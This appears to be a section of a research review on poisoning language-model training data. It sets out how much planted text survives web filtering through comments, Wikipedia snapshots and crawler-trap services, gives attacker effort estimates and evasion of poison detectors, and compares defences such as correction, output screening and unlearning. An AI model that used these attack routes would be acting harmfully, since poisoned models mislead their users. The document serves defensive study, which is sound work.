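A threshold for poisoning therefore means little unless the reader knows what was measured. The figure of 250 documents is for producing gibberish after a trigger. The 0.001% figure for vaccines is based on reviewers' judgments of harmful text, and the 52% topic share for capitals is based on a choice between two cities. None of these figures is the dose at which a model's advice changes.

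Count and share may affect different measures differently. Topic share seemed to decide the models' direct preference between capitals, but the single runs without true sentences gave no sign that those sentences had protected choices in the game. If that result held up, true pages would protect a model's direct answers but not the decisions that depend on them. An experiment that varies true and false documents separately should therefore include both a question about the fact and a task that uses it.

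## How published text reaches a training corpus

In the training experiments described so far, researchers put the false documents into the training data themselves. An attacker on the open web can only publish text and wait for developers to collect it. Developers then discard most of what they collect. For the web portion of Olmo 3's pretraining data, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents and trained on about 3.2 billion. The relevant dose is the number of false documents that remain, and topic share also depends on how many true ones remain.

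### From web page to training text

A program called a crawler first follows links and saves the pages it finds. Another program extracts the main text of each page, leaving out menus, scripts and other clutter. Developers then apply heuristic filters, which are simple rules about features such as length and repetition, and remove pages in languages they don't want. The table shows how these steps and the removal of duplicates affected Olmo 3's web pages.

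| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Extracted text from 104 Common Crawl archives | 252.6 billion |
| Heuristic and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of long passages repeated across pages | 9.7 billion |

Deduplication keeps one copy of each text, so an article posted on 1,000 sites may count only once in training. It also removes copies of true text, such as a news agency report that hundreds of newspapers carry.

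Ettinger's team then scored the remaining pages for quality, using a classifier they had trained to distinguish chatbot conversations and a forum of simple explanations from ordinary web pages. A high score therefore means that a page reads like a good answer, whether or not the answer is correct. The team sorted the pages by subject and score, dropped low-scoring ones and repeated the highest-scoring ones. In one of their examples, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. A true page could therefore appear seven times and a false one not at all, or the reverse.

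### Comments under other people's articles

Someone who doesn't own a popular website can still post comments on one. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training corpus, using a method they call HalfLife. It multiplies the probability that a crawled page has comments by the probability that a comment survives text extraction and the probability that the page then passes the filters:

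P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025. In stored copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with short planted exchanges, and 71.9% of the exchanges remained after extraction. Of the pages that still contained them, 28.8% passed the heuristic filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, so 5.5% passed all three stages. These rates imply that a planted exchange would survive the whole process on about 0.13% of all pages, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

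The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues found that swapping in the planted comments had no significant effect on the pass rate. They also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve the pass rate.

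The estimate leaves out several obstacles. Nobody posted anything on a live site, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators or spam filters. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections let people post without an account. If those pages fare like the rest, the overall figure would fall to about 0.03% for an attacker limited to them. The sample also contained only pages that Common Crawl had already saved.

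The filters came from a single open pipeline, the one behind Olmo 3, and commercial developers don't publish theirs. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Extractor* that switching only the text extractor can substantially change which pages pass the same filters.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents available for Olmo 3. But the 0.13% is a share of pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's share is measured after filtering. Of 252.6 billion pages, 0.13% is about 330 million, or perhaps 80 million after deduplication, compared with 6.7 million documents from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, so comparing the percentages understates how much text could enter the corpus by this route. The 0.13% is still an upper limit, because reaching it would require commenting on every page that has a comment section.

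Graf and colleagues found that advertising slots are not a workable route into a training corpus. They examined more than a million slots on stored pages and found no text advertisements, because most slots are empty until a browser fills them. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction doesn't reach, and none of the remaining text came from an advertiser. They excluded sponsored articles, which are part of the page and may well survive text extraction.

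### Rewriting by another model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters, asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The planted claim that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. The random characters that the gibberish backdoor relies on survived in 1.2%. In a third test, the harmful content in a backdoor's example answers survived in 70.0% of documents, but the backdoor's trigger survived in only 6.7%.

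Rewriting is therefore a much better defence against backdoors than against belief poisoning, which works through the meaning that a paraphrase is supposed to preserve. Rewriting may even help an attacker by turning a carelessly written comment into formal prose, which models tend to favour when sources conflict. Whether rewriting changes topic share depends on how many true claims it loses, but Graf and colleagues measured only the loss of planted claims.

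Developers also rewrite web text as exercises. Of the 100 billion tokens that Olmo 3 trained on straight after pretraining, 5.9 billion came from Reddit discussions that a model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions. The team chose forums on academic subjects, but a false claim in one of them could still become a question with the false answer marked as correct.

### Wikipedia snapshots

Before HalfLife, the best-known estimate of how much training text an outsider could reach was for Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers tend to use periodic snapshots of the site, which preserve each article as it stood at that moment. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that these snapshots were taken at predictable times. A false edit made shortly before a snapshot could stay in it permanently, even if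 editors removed the edit from the live site within hours.

Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They add that limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users would probably prevent anyone from reaching these rates.

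Zhang and colleagues combined the English figure with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the original OLMo's training data and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that corpus. This estimate counts every word of an edited article as poisoned, but a real edit might change one sentence.

In Olmo 3, Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04% of the pretraining tokens, so the same calculation gives about 0.003%. This makes the attack roughly 100 times weaker if its effect depends on the poison's share of the corpus, but only a little weaker if it depends on the number of poisoned documents, because 6.5% of the 4.2 million documents from these sources is still about 275,000. Wikipedia has a larger role after pretraining, when reading exercises that a model wrote from its articles make up 3% of the next 100 billion tokens.

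The snapshots have changed since 2023. In January 2026, Wikipedia's parent organisation, the Wikimedia Foundation, reduced them from two a month to one and decided to publish files from a new export process alongside the old ones (*Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The new process draws on a table of current articles that the Foundation updates daily. The Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now marks the old text files as deprecated, although staff said in January that the old system would keep producing its file of current articles. The 6.5% estimate may still apply to that file, but nobody seems to have repeated the analysis for the new process.

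An edit that Wikipedia's editors accept doesn't depend on timing. *Small edits, large models* (2026) documents how advocates made factual edits that survived ordinary editorial review and influenced language models. Such edits can change which facts about a subject a model learns, even though the edits are true.

### True and false pages under the same filters

Filtering always lowers the poison count, but it lowers topic share only if it removes false pages at a higher rate than true ones. Suppose that people have published m false pages and t true ones on a topic, and that fractions a and b of them survive. The topic share in the corpus is then

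am / (am + bt)

If a pipeline discards 95% of both true and false pages on a topic, 1,000 false pages become 50, but their share of the topic's pages stays the same. If false pages start at 10% of those pages, their share falls to about 5% when they survive half as often as true pages, and rises to 25% when they survive three times as often.

Some true pages may never be collected, even before any filter runs. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask particular crawlers to stay away, and the major AI crawlers generally comply. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared these files on reputable news sites and on sites known for misinformation. They found that 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

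Between 40 and 50% of reputable sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, compared with under 5% of misinformation sites. If blocking removed 45% of the true pages on a topic and 5% of the false ones, the false pages' share would rise from 10% to about 16%. The real change is probably smaller for major news stories, because other sites repeat what the reputable ones report.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested filters on faulty text that opponents of AI deliberately serve to crawlers. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a service that supplies such text. Human reviewers found at least one error, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 69.6% of the prose documents they checked. The researchers then ran the prose and two kinds of ordinary text through their reproductions of three public pipelines.

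| Text | Survives FineWeb | Survives C4 | Survives DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survived more often than unfiltered web pages in two of the three pipelines. But only 28.1% of the web pages were in English, and the pipelines are meant to keep only English. If every web page that survived was in English, about 31%, 54% and 0.7% of the English pages survived, so Poison Fountain's text survived less often than ordinary English pages. Under FineWeb, it survived about 40 times as often as real technical documentation, even though most of it imitates such documentation. The ratio of a to b can therefore be above or below 1, depending on the pipeline and the kind of true pages.

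None of the pipelines removed text because it was wrong. This was clearest for code, where reviewers found errors in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's documents before filtering and in 65.2% of those that remained.

Some of this material has already reached training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026, 14 of them from Poison Fountain. They also searched 443 million documents of FineWeb, a widely used training corpus, and found one page of random text from a tool that traps crawlers in endless links. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't train models to test whether the material had an effect.

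### The effort each rule implies

HalfLife lets us compare how much work an attacker would face if success depended on the number of poisoned pages and if it depended on their share of the pages on a topic. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker has to try n/p pages to get n poisoned pages into a corpus, where p is the overall probability of inclusion. The table uses p = 0.13% for both a small and a large topic, and assumes the attacker wants a 10% share of the topic's pages.

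| | Small topic | Large topic |
|---|---|---|
| True documents in the final corpus | 900 | 900,000 |
| False documents needed if 250 are enough | 250 | 250 |
| Pages to try | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| False documents needed for a 10% topic share | 100 | 100,000 |
| Pages to try | 77,000 | 77 million |

The two rules require the same number of false documents when a topic has 2,250 true ones. For smaller topics, reaching the required topic share takes fewer false documents, provided that so few are enough for the model to learn the claim. For larger topics, the number needed to reach that share grows in proportion to the topic's size.

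An attacker would have to post far fewer comments than there are pages to try, because most of those pages have no comment section. About one posted comment in 25 would survive, so the attacker would need to post roughly 6,000 comments for 250 documents and 2.5 million for 100,000. The archives behind Olmo 3 hold about 2.4 billion pages each, and about 80 million of those would have comments at the rate Graf and colleagues found. The larger campaign would therefore have to reach about one in 30 of the pages with comments. Most would be articles on other subjects, where moderators would have good reason to delete the attacker's comments.

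The estimate of 190,000 pages is too low if the number of poisoned tokens matters more than the number of documents. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain perhaps 15,000 tokens. That is less than the smallest dose Graf and colleagues used in their training runs, and far less than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 backdoor documents of Souly and colleagues. Matching the backdoor's token count would take about 7,000 surviving comments, and an attacker would have to try more than five million pages to get them. A 10% share of a topic is also harder to reach when measured in tokens, because a typical article is much longer than a comment.

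Publishers with their own sites can post text without relying on comment sections, but crawlers still have to find their pages. The Pravda network published roughly 3.6 million articles in 2024. If one in 25 survived filtering, about 144,000 would remain. That would be enough for a 10% share of the large topic if all of them covered it, but they cover many different stories, and deduplication would remove the copies among them.

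## Adding true text, filtering and correction

A developer who suspects false text in a training corpus can delete it, correct it or try to outweigh it with true text. The best choice depends on whether the effect of false documents is determined by their number or by their share of the documents on the topic. For example, if a corpus contains 1,000 false documents and 1,000 true ones on the same question, adding 2,000 true documents reduces the false share from a half to a quarter but leaves the number of false documents unchanged.

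| Remedy | False documents left | Topic share of the false documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50% |
| Add 1,000 true documents | 1,000 | 33% |
| Delete 500 false documents | 500 | 33% |
| Correct 500 false documents | 500 | 25% |

If the number of false documents alone determines whether a model adopts a false claim, adding true documents has no effect, and deleting a false document works as well as correcting it. Removing only some of the false documents may not help either. If 250 are enough to plant the claim, a developer who finds and removes 500 of the 1,000 has not protected the model, because 500 remain.

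If the effect of poison depends on its share of the text about a topic, every remedy in the table helps, and correction helps most because it replaces a false document with a true one. In the dilution formula, deleting a fraction r of the false documents multiplies the odds of the false answer by 1 − r, and multiplying the number of true documents by k divides those odds by k. A filter that removes 90% of the poison therefore lowers the odds as much as a tenfold increase in true text.

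A developer can add true text without finding the poison, but still has to know which topics need protection, because an attacker can pick any one of millions of questions. In a corpus of fixed length, the developer can't double the weight of true text on all of them, and obscure topics have little true text to repeat. A language model could write more as easily as attackers write false articles, but someone would have to supply the facts.

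### Deleting false examples or correcting them

Comparing deletion with correction also tests the two hypotheses, since the two methods should work equally well only if the number of poisoned examples determines the effect. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) made this comparison in fine-tuning. Epifano trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many ordinary chat examples. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. A judge model rated the trained model's answers to 56 general questions.

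In some runs he deleted a quarter or half of the bad advice, and in others he replaced those examples with correct answers to the same questions. All runs had the same number of training steps, so after deletion the model trained on some of the remaining examples more than once. The second column below accounts for this repetition. The third is based on the assumption that the chat examples contained almost no medical advice.

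| Change to the bad advice | Bad examples in training, counting repeats | Bad share of the medical examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,800 | 100% | 28.5% |
| 25% deleted | 5,900 | 100% | 26.8% |
| 50% deleted | 4,600 | 100% | 26.3% |
| 25% corrected | 5,100 | 75% | 19.5% |
| 50% corrected | 3,400 | 50% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad advice left fewer bad examples than correcting a quarter of it, and they made up a smaller share of the whole dataset (33% against 38%). But deletion left more misalignment, so neither the number of bad examples nor their share of the dataset can explain the results. Their share of the examples on the same topic ranks the results correctly, and as that share falls, the rate of misaligned answers falls roughly in proportion.

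Scores on 200 held-out medical questions, a closer test of false medical beliefs than misaligned answers to general questions, showed a similar pattern. On a 100-point scale, correcting a quarter of the bad advice raised answer quality by 12.9 points more than deleting it, and correcting half raised it by 26.1 points more than deleting half. Correction also worked better than deletion in a Gemma model and with bad financial advice. Each comparison rests on three training runs, and the training examples were direct answers to users' questions, unlike most web pages.

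Correct answers to other medical questions helped less. When Epifano replaced a quarter of the bad advice with an equal number of correct answers to new questions, misalignment averaged about five points higher than when he corrected the original examples. This fits a narrow definition of competing evidence, where true text matters most if it answers the same question as the poison.

### Training a poisoned model on the facts

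A developer may discover a false belief only after training. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals for some countries, then tested two remedies. One was further training on neutral text that didn't mention those countries, and the other was the same amount of training on true statements about their capitals.

Training on neutral text did not remove the false answers. In one set of runs, the model's reply began with the false capital for 121 of 165 prompts before training on neutral text and 146 afterwards. In single runs with Llama and Gemma, almost all the false statements also survived training on fresh neutral text. Training on true statements removed the false answers, and the false capitals did not return during a further 512,000 tokens of text that left out the affected countries. These results suggest that a developer can't rely on later unrelated training to remove a false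 belief. When Epifano retrained models that were already misaligned, corrections likewise reduced misaligned answers by 12.5 percentage points more than an equal amount of ordinary chat did.

Tian and Rizoiu then checked whether correction also repaired the decisions in their capital-guessing game. They had poisoned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model either by replacing the true statements about the target countries with false ones or by adding false statements alongside the true ones. The table gives averages over three runs after correction.

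| Original poisoning | True capital preferred in direct questions | Correct choices in the game |
|---|---|---|
| False statements replaced true ones | 96.4–100% across runs | 10.8% |
| False statements added to true ones | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Random guessing would score 12.5% in the game. Clean models given the same corrective training as the replacement models still scored 88.4%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the collapse.

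The replacement models had lost the ability to answer the game's yes-or-no questions, and said "true" about half the time whether or not it was the right answer. They had not gone back to the false capitals, which they chose on only 25 of 825 boards. Before correction, they had still chosen the true capital on 81 to 94% of boards, so the corrective training seems to have caused the damage, but only in models that had previously been poisoned.

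The poisoned models preferred the false capitals in both studies, but those that had also trained on the true ones kept most of their ability to use the facts after correction. One explanation is that true statements in the original mixture protected the model in a way that direct questions didn't show. If so, competing evidence can make a model easier to repair even when the model still answers falsely before correction.

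The two studies differed in other ways. In the replacement study, each country's false capital was the true capital of another target country, so correction had to undo a set of swaps. That could be harder than removing unrelated false statements. In the study that kept the true statements, some clean models' game scores fell below 80%, which makes that study's results less reliable. Tian and Rizoiu don't attribute the difference solely to the true statements. To isolate the effect of those statements, they would need to repeat the experiment with the same false capitals and change only whether the true statements stay in the mixture.

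The false answer partly remained even where the decisions mostly recovered. When told to use the false capital, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for clean models given the same corrective training. Their preference for the true capital was also much weaker than the clean models'.

True text can introduce errors. In the bushfire experiment, models trained on corrected posts misstated the number of people charged with lighting fires in 18 of 36 answers, often giving 14 instead of 24. Models trained on the misleading posts did so in 17 answers, and models trained on neutral text in two. The models apparently learned from the corrected posts to give a number, but didn't reliably learn the correct one.

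A developer can also put the true fact in the prompt. In a small test with one corrected model, this raised the score in the capital game from 43 to 55 out of 55, while an irrelevant fact raised it to 44. When prompts explained the difference between arson charges and other legal action, the models trained on the misleading bushfire posts stopped claiming that police had arrested people for arson. Adding a fact to the prompt does not change the model's parameters, so it helps only when the prompt includes the right fact.

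### Screening the output

Another approach is to let the model make mistakes and catch them before the user reads them, which could work whether count or topic share decides. Alber and colleagues tested a screen of this kind in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. It compares the model's claims with a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relationships between them:

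1. GPT-4 extracts each medical claim from a passage as a triplet, such as "aspirin – treats – headache".
2. A smaller language model matches each part of the triplet to the closest entry in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. A program looks for the matched triplet in the graph. If the triplet isn't there, the program flags the claim as potentially harmful.
4. If the original claim was negative, the program reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no link saying that it does.

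The graph, called BIOS, came from an algorithm that extracted relationships from PubMed papers. The researchers used a reduced version with 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 85.7%. But harmful passages were unusually common in the test. The reported accuracy of 78.1% implies that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen also flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If it flagged harmful and harmless text at the same rates in a chatbot's medical answers, and only 5% of those answers were harmful, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every harmful answer it caught.

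The screen's accuracy depends heavily on which graph it uses. With the Unified Medical Language System, a vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, the screen caught 94.5% of harmful passages, but by the same calculation it also flagged about nine in ten harmless ones. That graph has few clinical relationships; for instance, it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy.

If a newly discovered treatment isn't in the graph yet, the screen flags a true statement that the treatment works and passes a false statement that it doesn't. A triplet also has no obvious place for a dose or a type of patient, so a claim can match the graph and still be dangerous.

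Alber and colleagues also tried three simpler remedies. They told the model to follow evidence-based medicine, added relevant PubMed abstracts to its prompt, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output. The models had no instruction training, so they may not have been able to use the instruction or the abstracts. The fine-tuning data covered medicine broadly, so little of it may have contradicted the planted claims.

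### Filtering by source

Filtering before training avoids the cost of checking every answer. Graf and colleagues propose three measures aimed at planted comments:

- **Comment-aware extraction** separates comments from the article above them, then removes them or applies stricter filters to them.
- **Provenance filtering** gives less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
- **Snapshot comparison** checks a page against earlier copies and treats newly added comments as a higher risk.

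They did not test any of these. Removing every comment would certainly block this route, but it would also remove true information, such as a reader's correction to a false article. If what a model learns about a topic depends on the share of text on it that is false, removing comments helps only when they are false more often than the rest of that text. Provenance filtering could penalise a good article merely because it has an open comment form. Treating comments separately from articles would avoid this. Snapshot comparison would flag many honest comments, since readers usually post after an article appears, and it would miss a planted comment that was there when the crawler first visited.

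Website owners could also require accounts, limit how fast people can post and look for repetitive comments. The publishing software WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so changing its default settings could affect many sites. When the researchers tested it locally, a default installation that allowed anonymous comments accepted automated posts by all three methods they tried.

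None of this stops an attacker who owns the websites. A developer can block known domains, as the makers of TildeOpen did with the Pravda network, but new domains are cheap. A developer can also limit how many pages on one topic come from the same operator. If one operator publishes 10,000 of the 11,000 pages on a question, a limit of 100 cuts its share from 91% to 9%. It also brings the operator's count below 250, so it would probably help under either hypothesis. But it is hard to link sites to one operator when they use different names, as the accounts in the Chinese marketing network did.

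### Finding and unlearning poison

If the number of false documents determines whether poisoning works, the developer has to find most of them. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, tested a way to do this for models that summarise documents. Some of their poisoned examples had no trigger and contained a single changed fact, such as a wrong name or date in a summary.

One defence fine-tunes a model on the poisoned data, then estimates how much each training example influenced its performance on 1,000 clean documents. It selects the most influential 20% of examples and uses another model to check whether each summary agrees with its source. Finally, an unlearning step reverses the usual training to make the summaries that failed this check less probable. With 10% of the data poisoned, the selected examples included 74 to 81% of the factually altered ones, depending on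 the model. Unlearning removed the false behaviour in 82 to 85% of cases, with almost no loss in the quality of other summaries.

The researchers report that the full procedure found 86 to 90% of the altered examples, but it can't find any outside the most influential fifth of examples. If the reported rate counts only altered examples within that fifth, the overall rate is about 64 to 73%. An attacker who knows the method can also spread the poison across examples with high, medium and low influence, which lowered the reported detection rate for all types of poison from 90.4% to 73.8%.

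The method requires a source document for every summary. A false web article about a vaccine has no such document attached, so a developer would need another way to check it. Scale is also an obstacle, since the most influential fifth of Olmo 3's web documents would contain about 640 million pages.

Influence may also be a poor guide to which documents a developer should remove. Lee and colleagues, whom Epifano cites, deleted the training documents that several methods ranked as most responsible for seven behaviours of Olmo 3. For six of the seven, this worked no better than deleting documents at random. Epifano also failed to find the bad medical advice reliably, so he used examples he already knew were bad.

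Detecting poison from the finished model is harder still. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 poisoned models and searched for their triggers by trying thousands of words. This often worked for single-word triggers. But one attack used no trigger string and made models speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he came up. A search for unusual words can't find that unless the defender already suspects the target. Some poisoned models also scored differently on a general test of truthfulness. That might reveal tampering, but not which belief had changed, and measuring the difference requires a matching clean model, which most defenders won't have.

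A developer looking for false beliefs therefore has to ask the model about many specific subjects and compare its answers with a trusted reference or with those of an earlier version. An earlier version is useful only if it predates the poison, and even then the answers may differ because the world has changed.

### Who decides what is true

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that a model in training cannot distinguish a true update that contradicts what it has learned from a false fact. A filter that removes text conflicting with the model's existing answers would protect true beliefs from poison, but it would also block the news that a country has moved its capital, so someone outside the model has to decide which text to trust.

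An official record settles which city is a country's capital. In medicine, a knowledge graph built from published papers reflects what researchers have found so far, including mistaken findings. There may be no true answer to restore when the question is which brand of printer or running shoe is best. A developer could balance the number of pages favouring each brand, but that wouldn't be neutral if most independent tests favour one of them.

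Attackers also add text to change a model's answers. A government could require developers to give more weight to its own account of a war, and a company could favour products it sells. These changes would have the same effect on the model even if they were called corrections.

Limiting how many pages can come from one operator avoids some of these disputes, because the developer doesn't need to know which product is best. But the limit won't catch a false claim that many people sincerely repeat. Where experts disagree, a developer could add documents that explain the disagreement and the evidence on each side, then test whether the model describes both positions accurately. If the developer published a dated list of corrected claims with their sources, outsiders could challenge the corrections, and the developer could more easily reverse one if the evidence changed.
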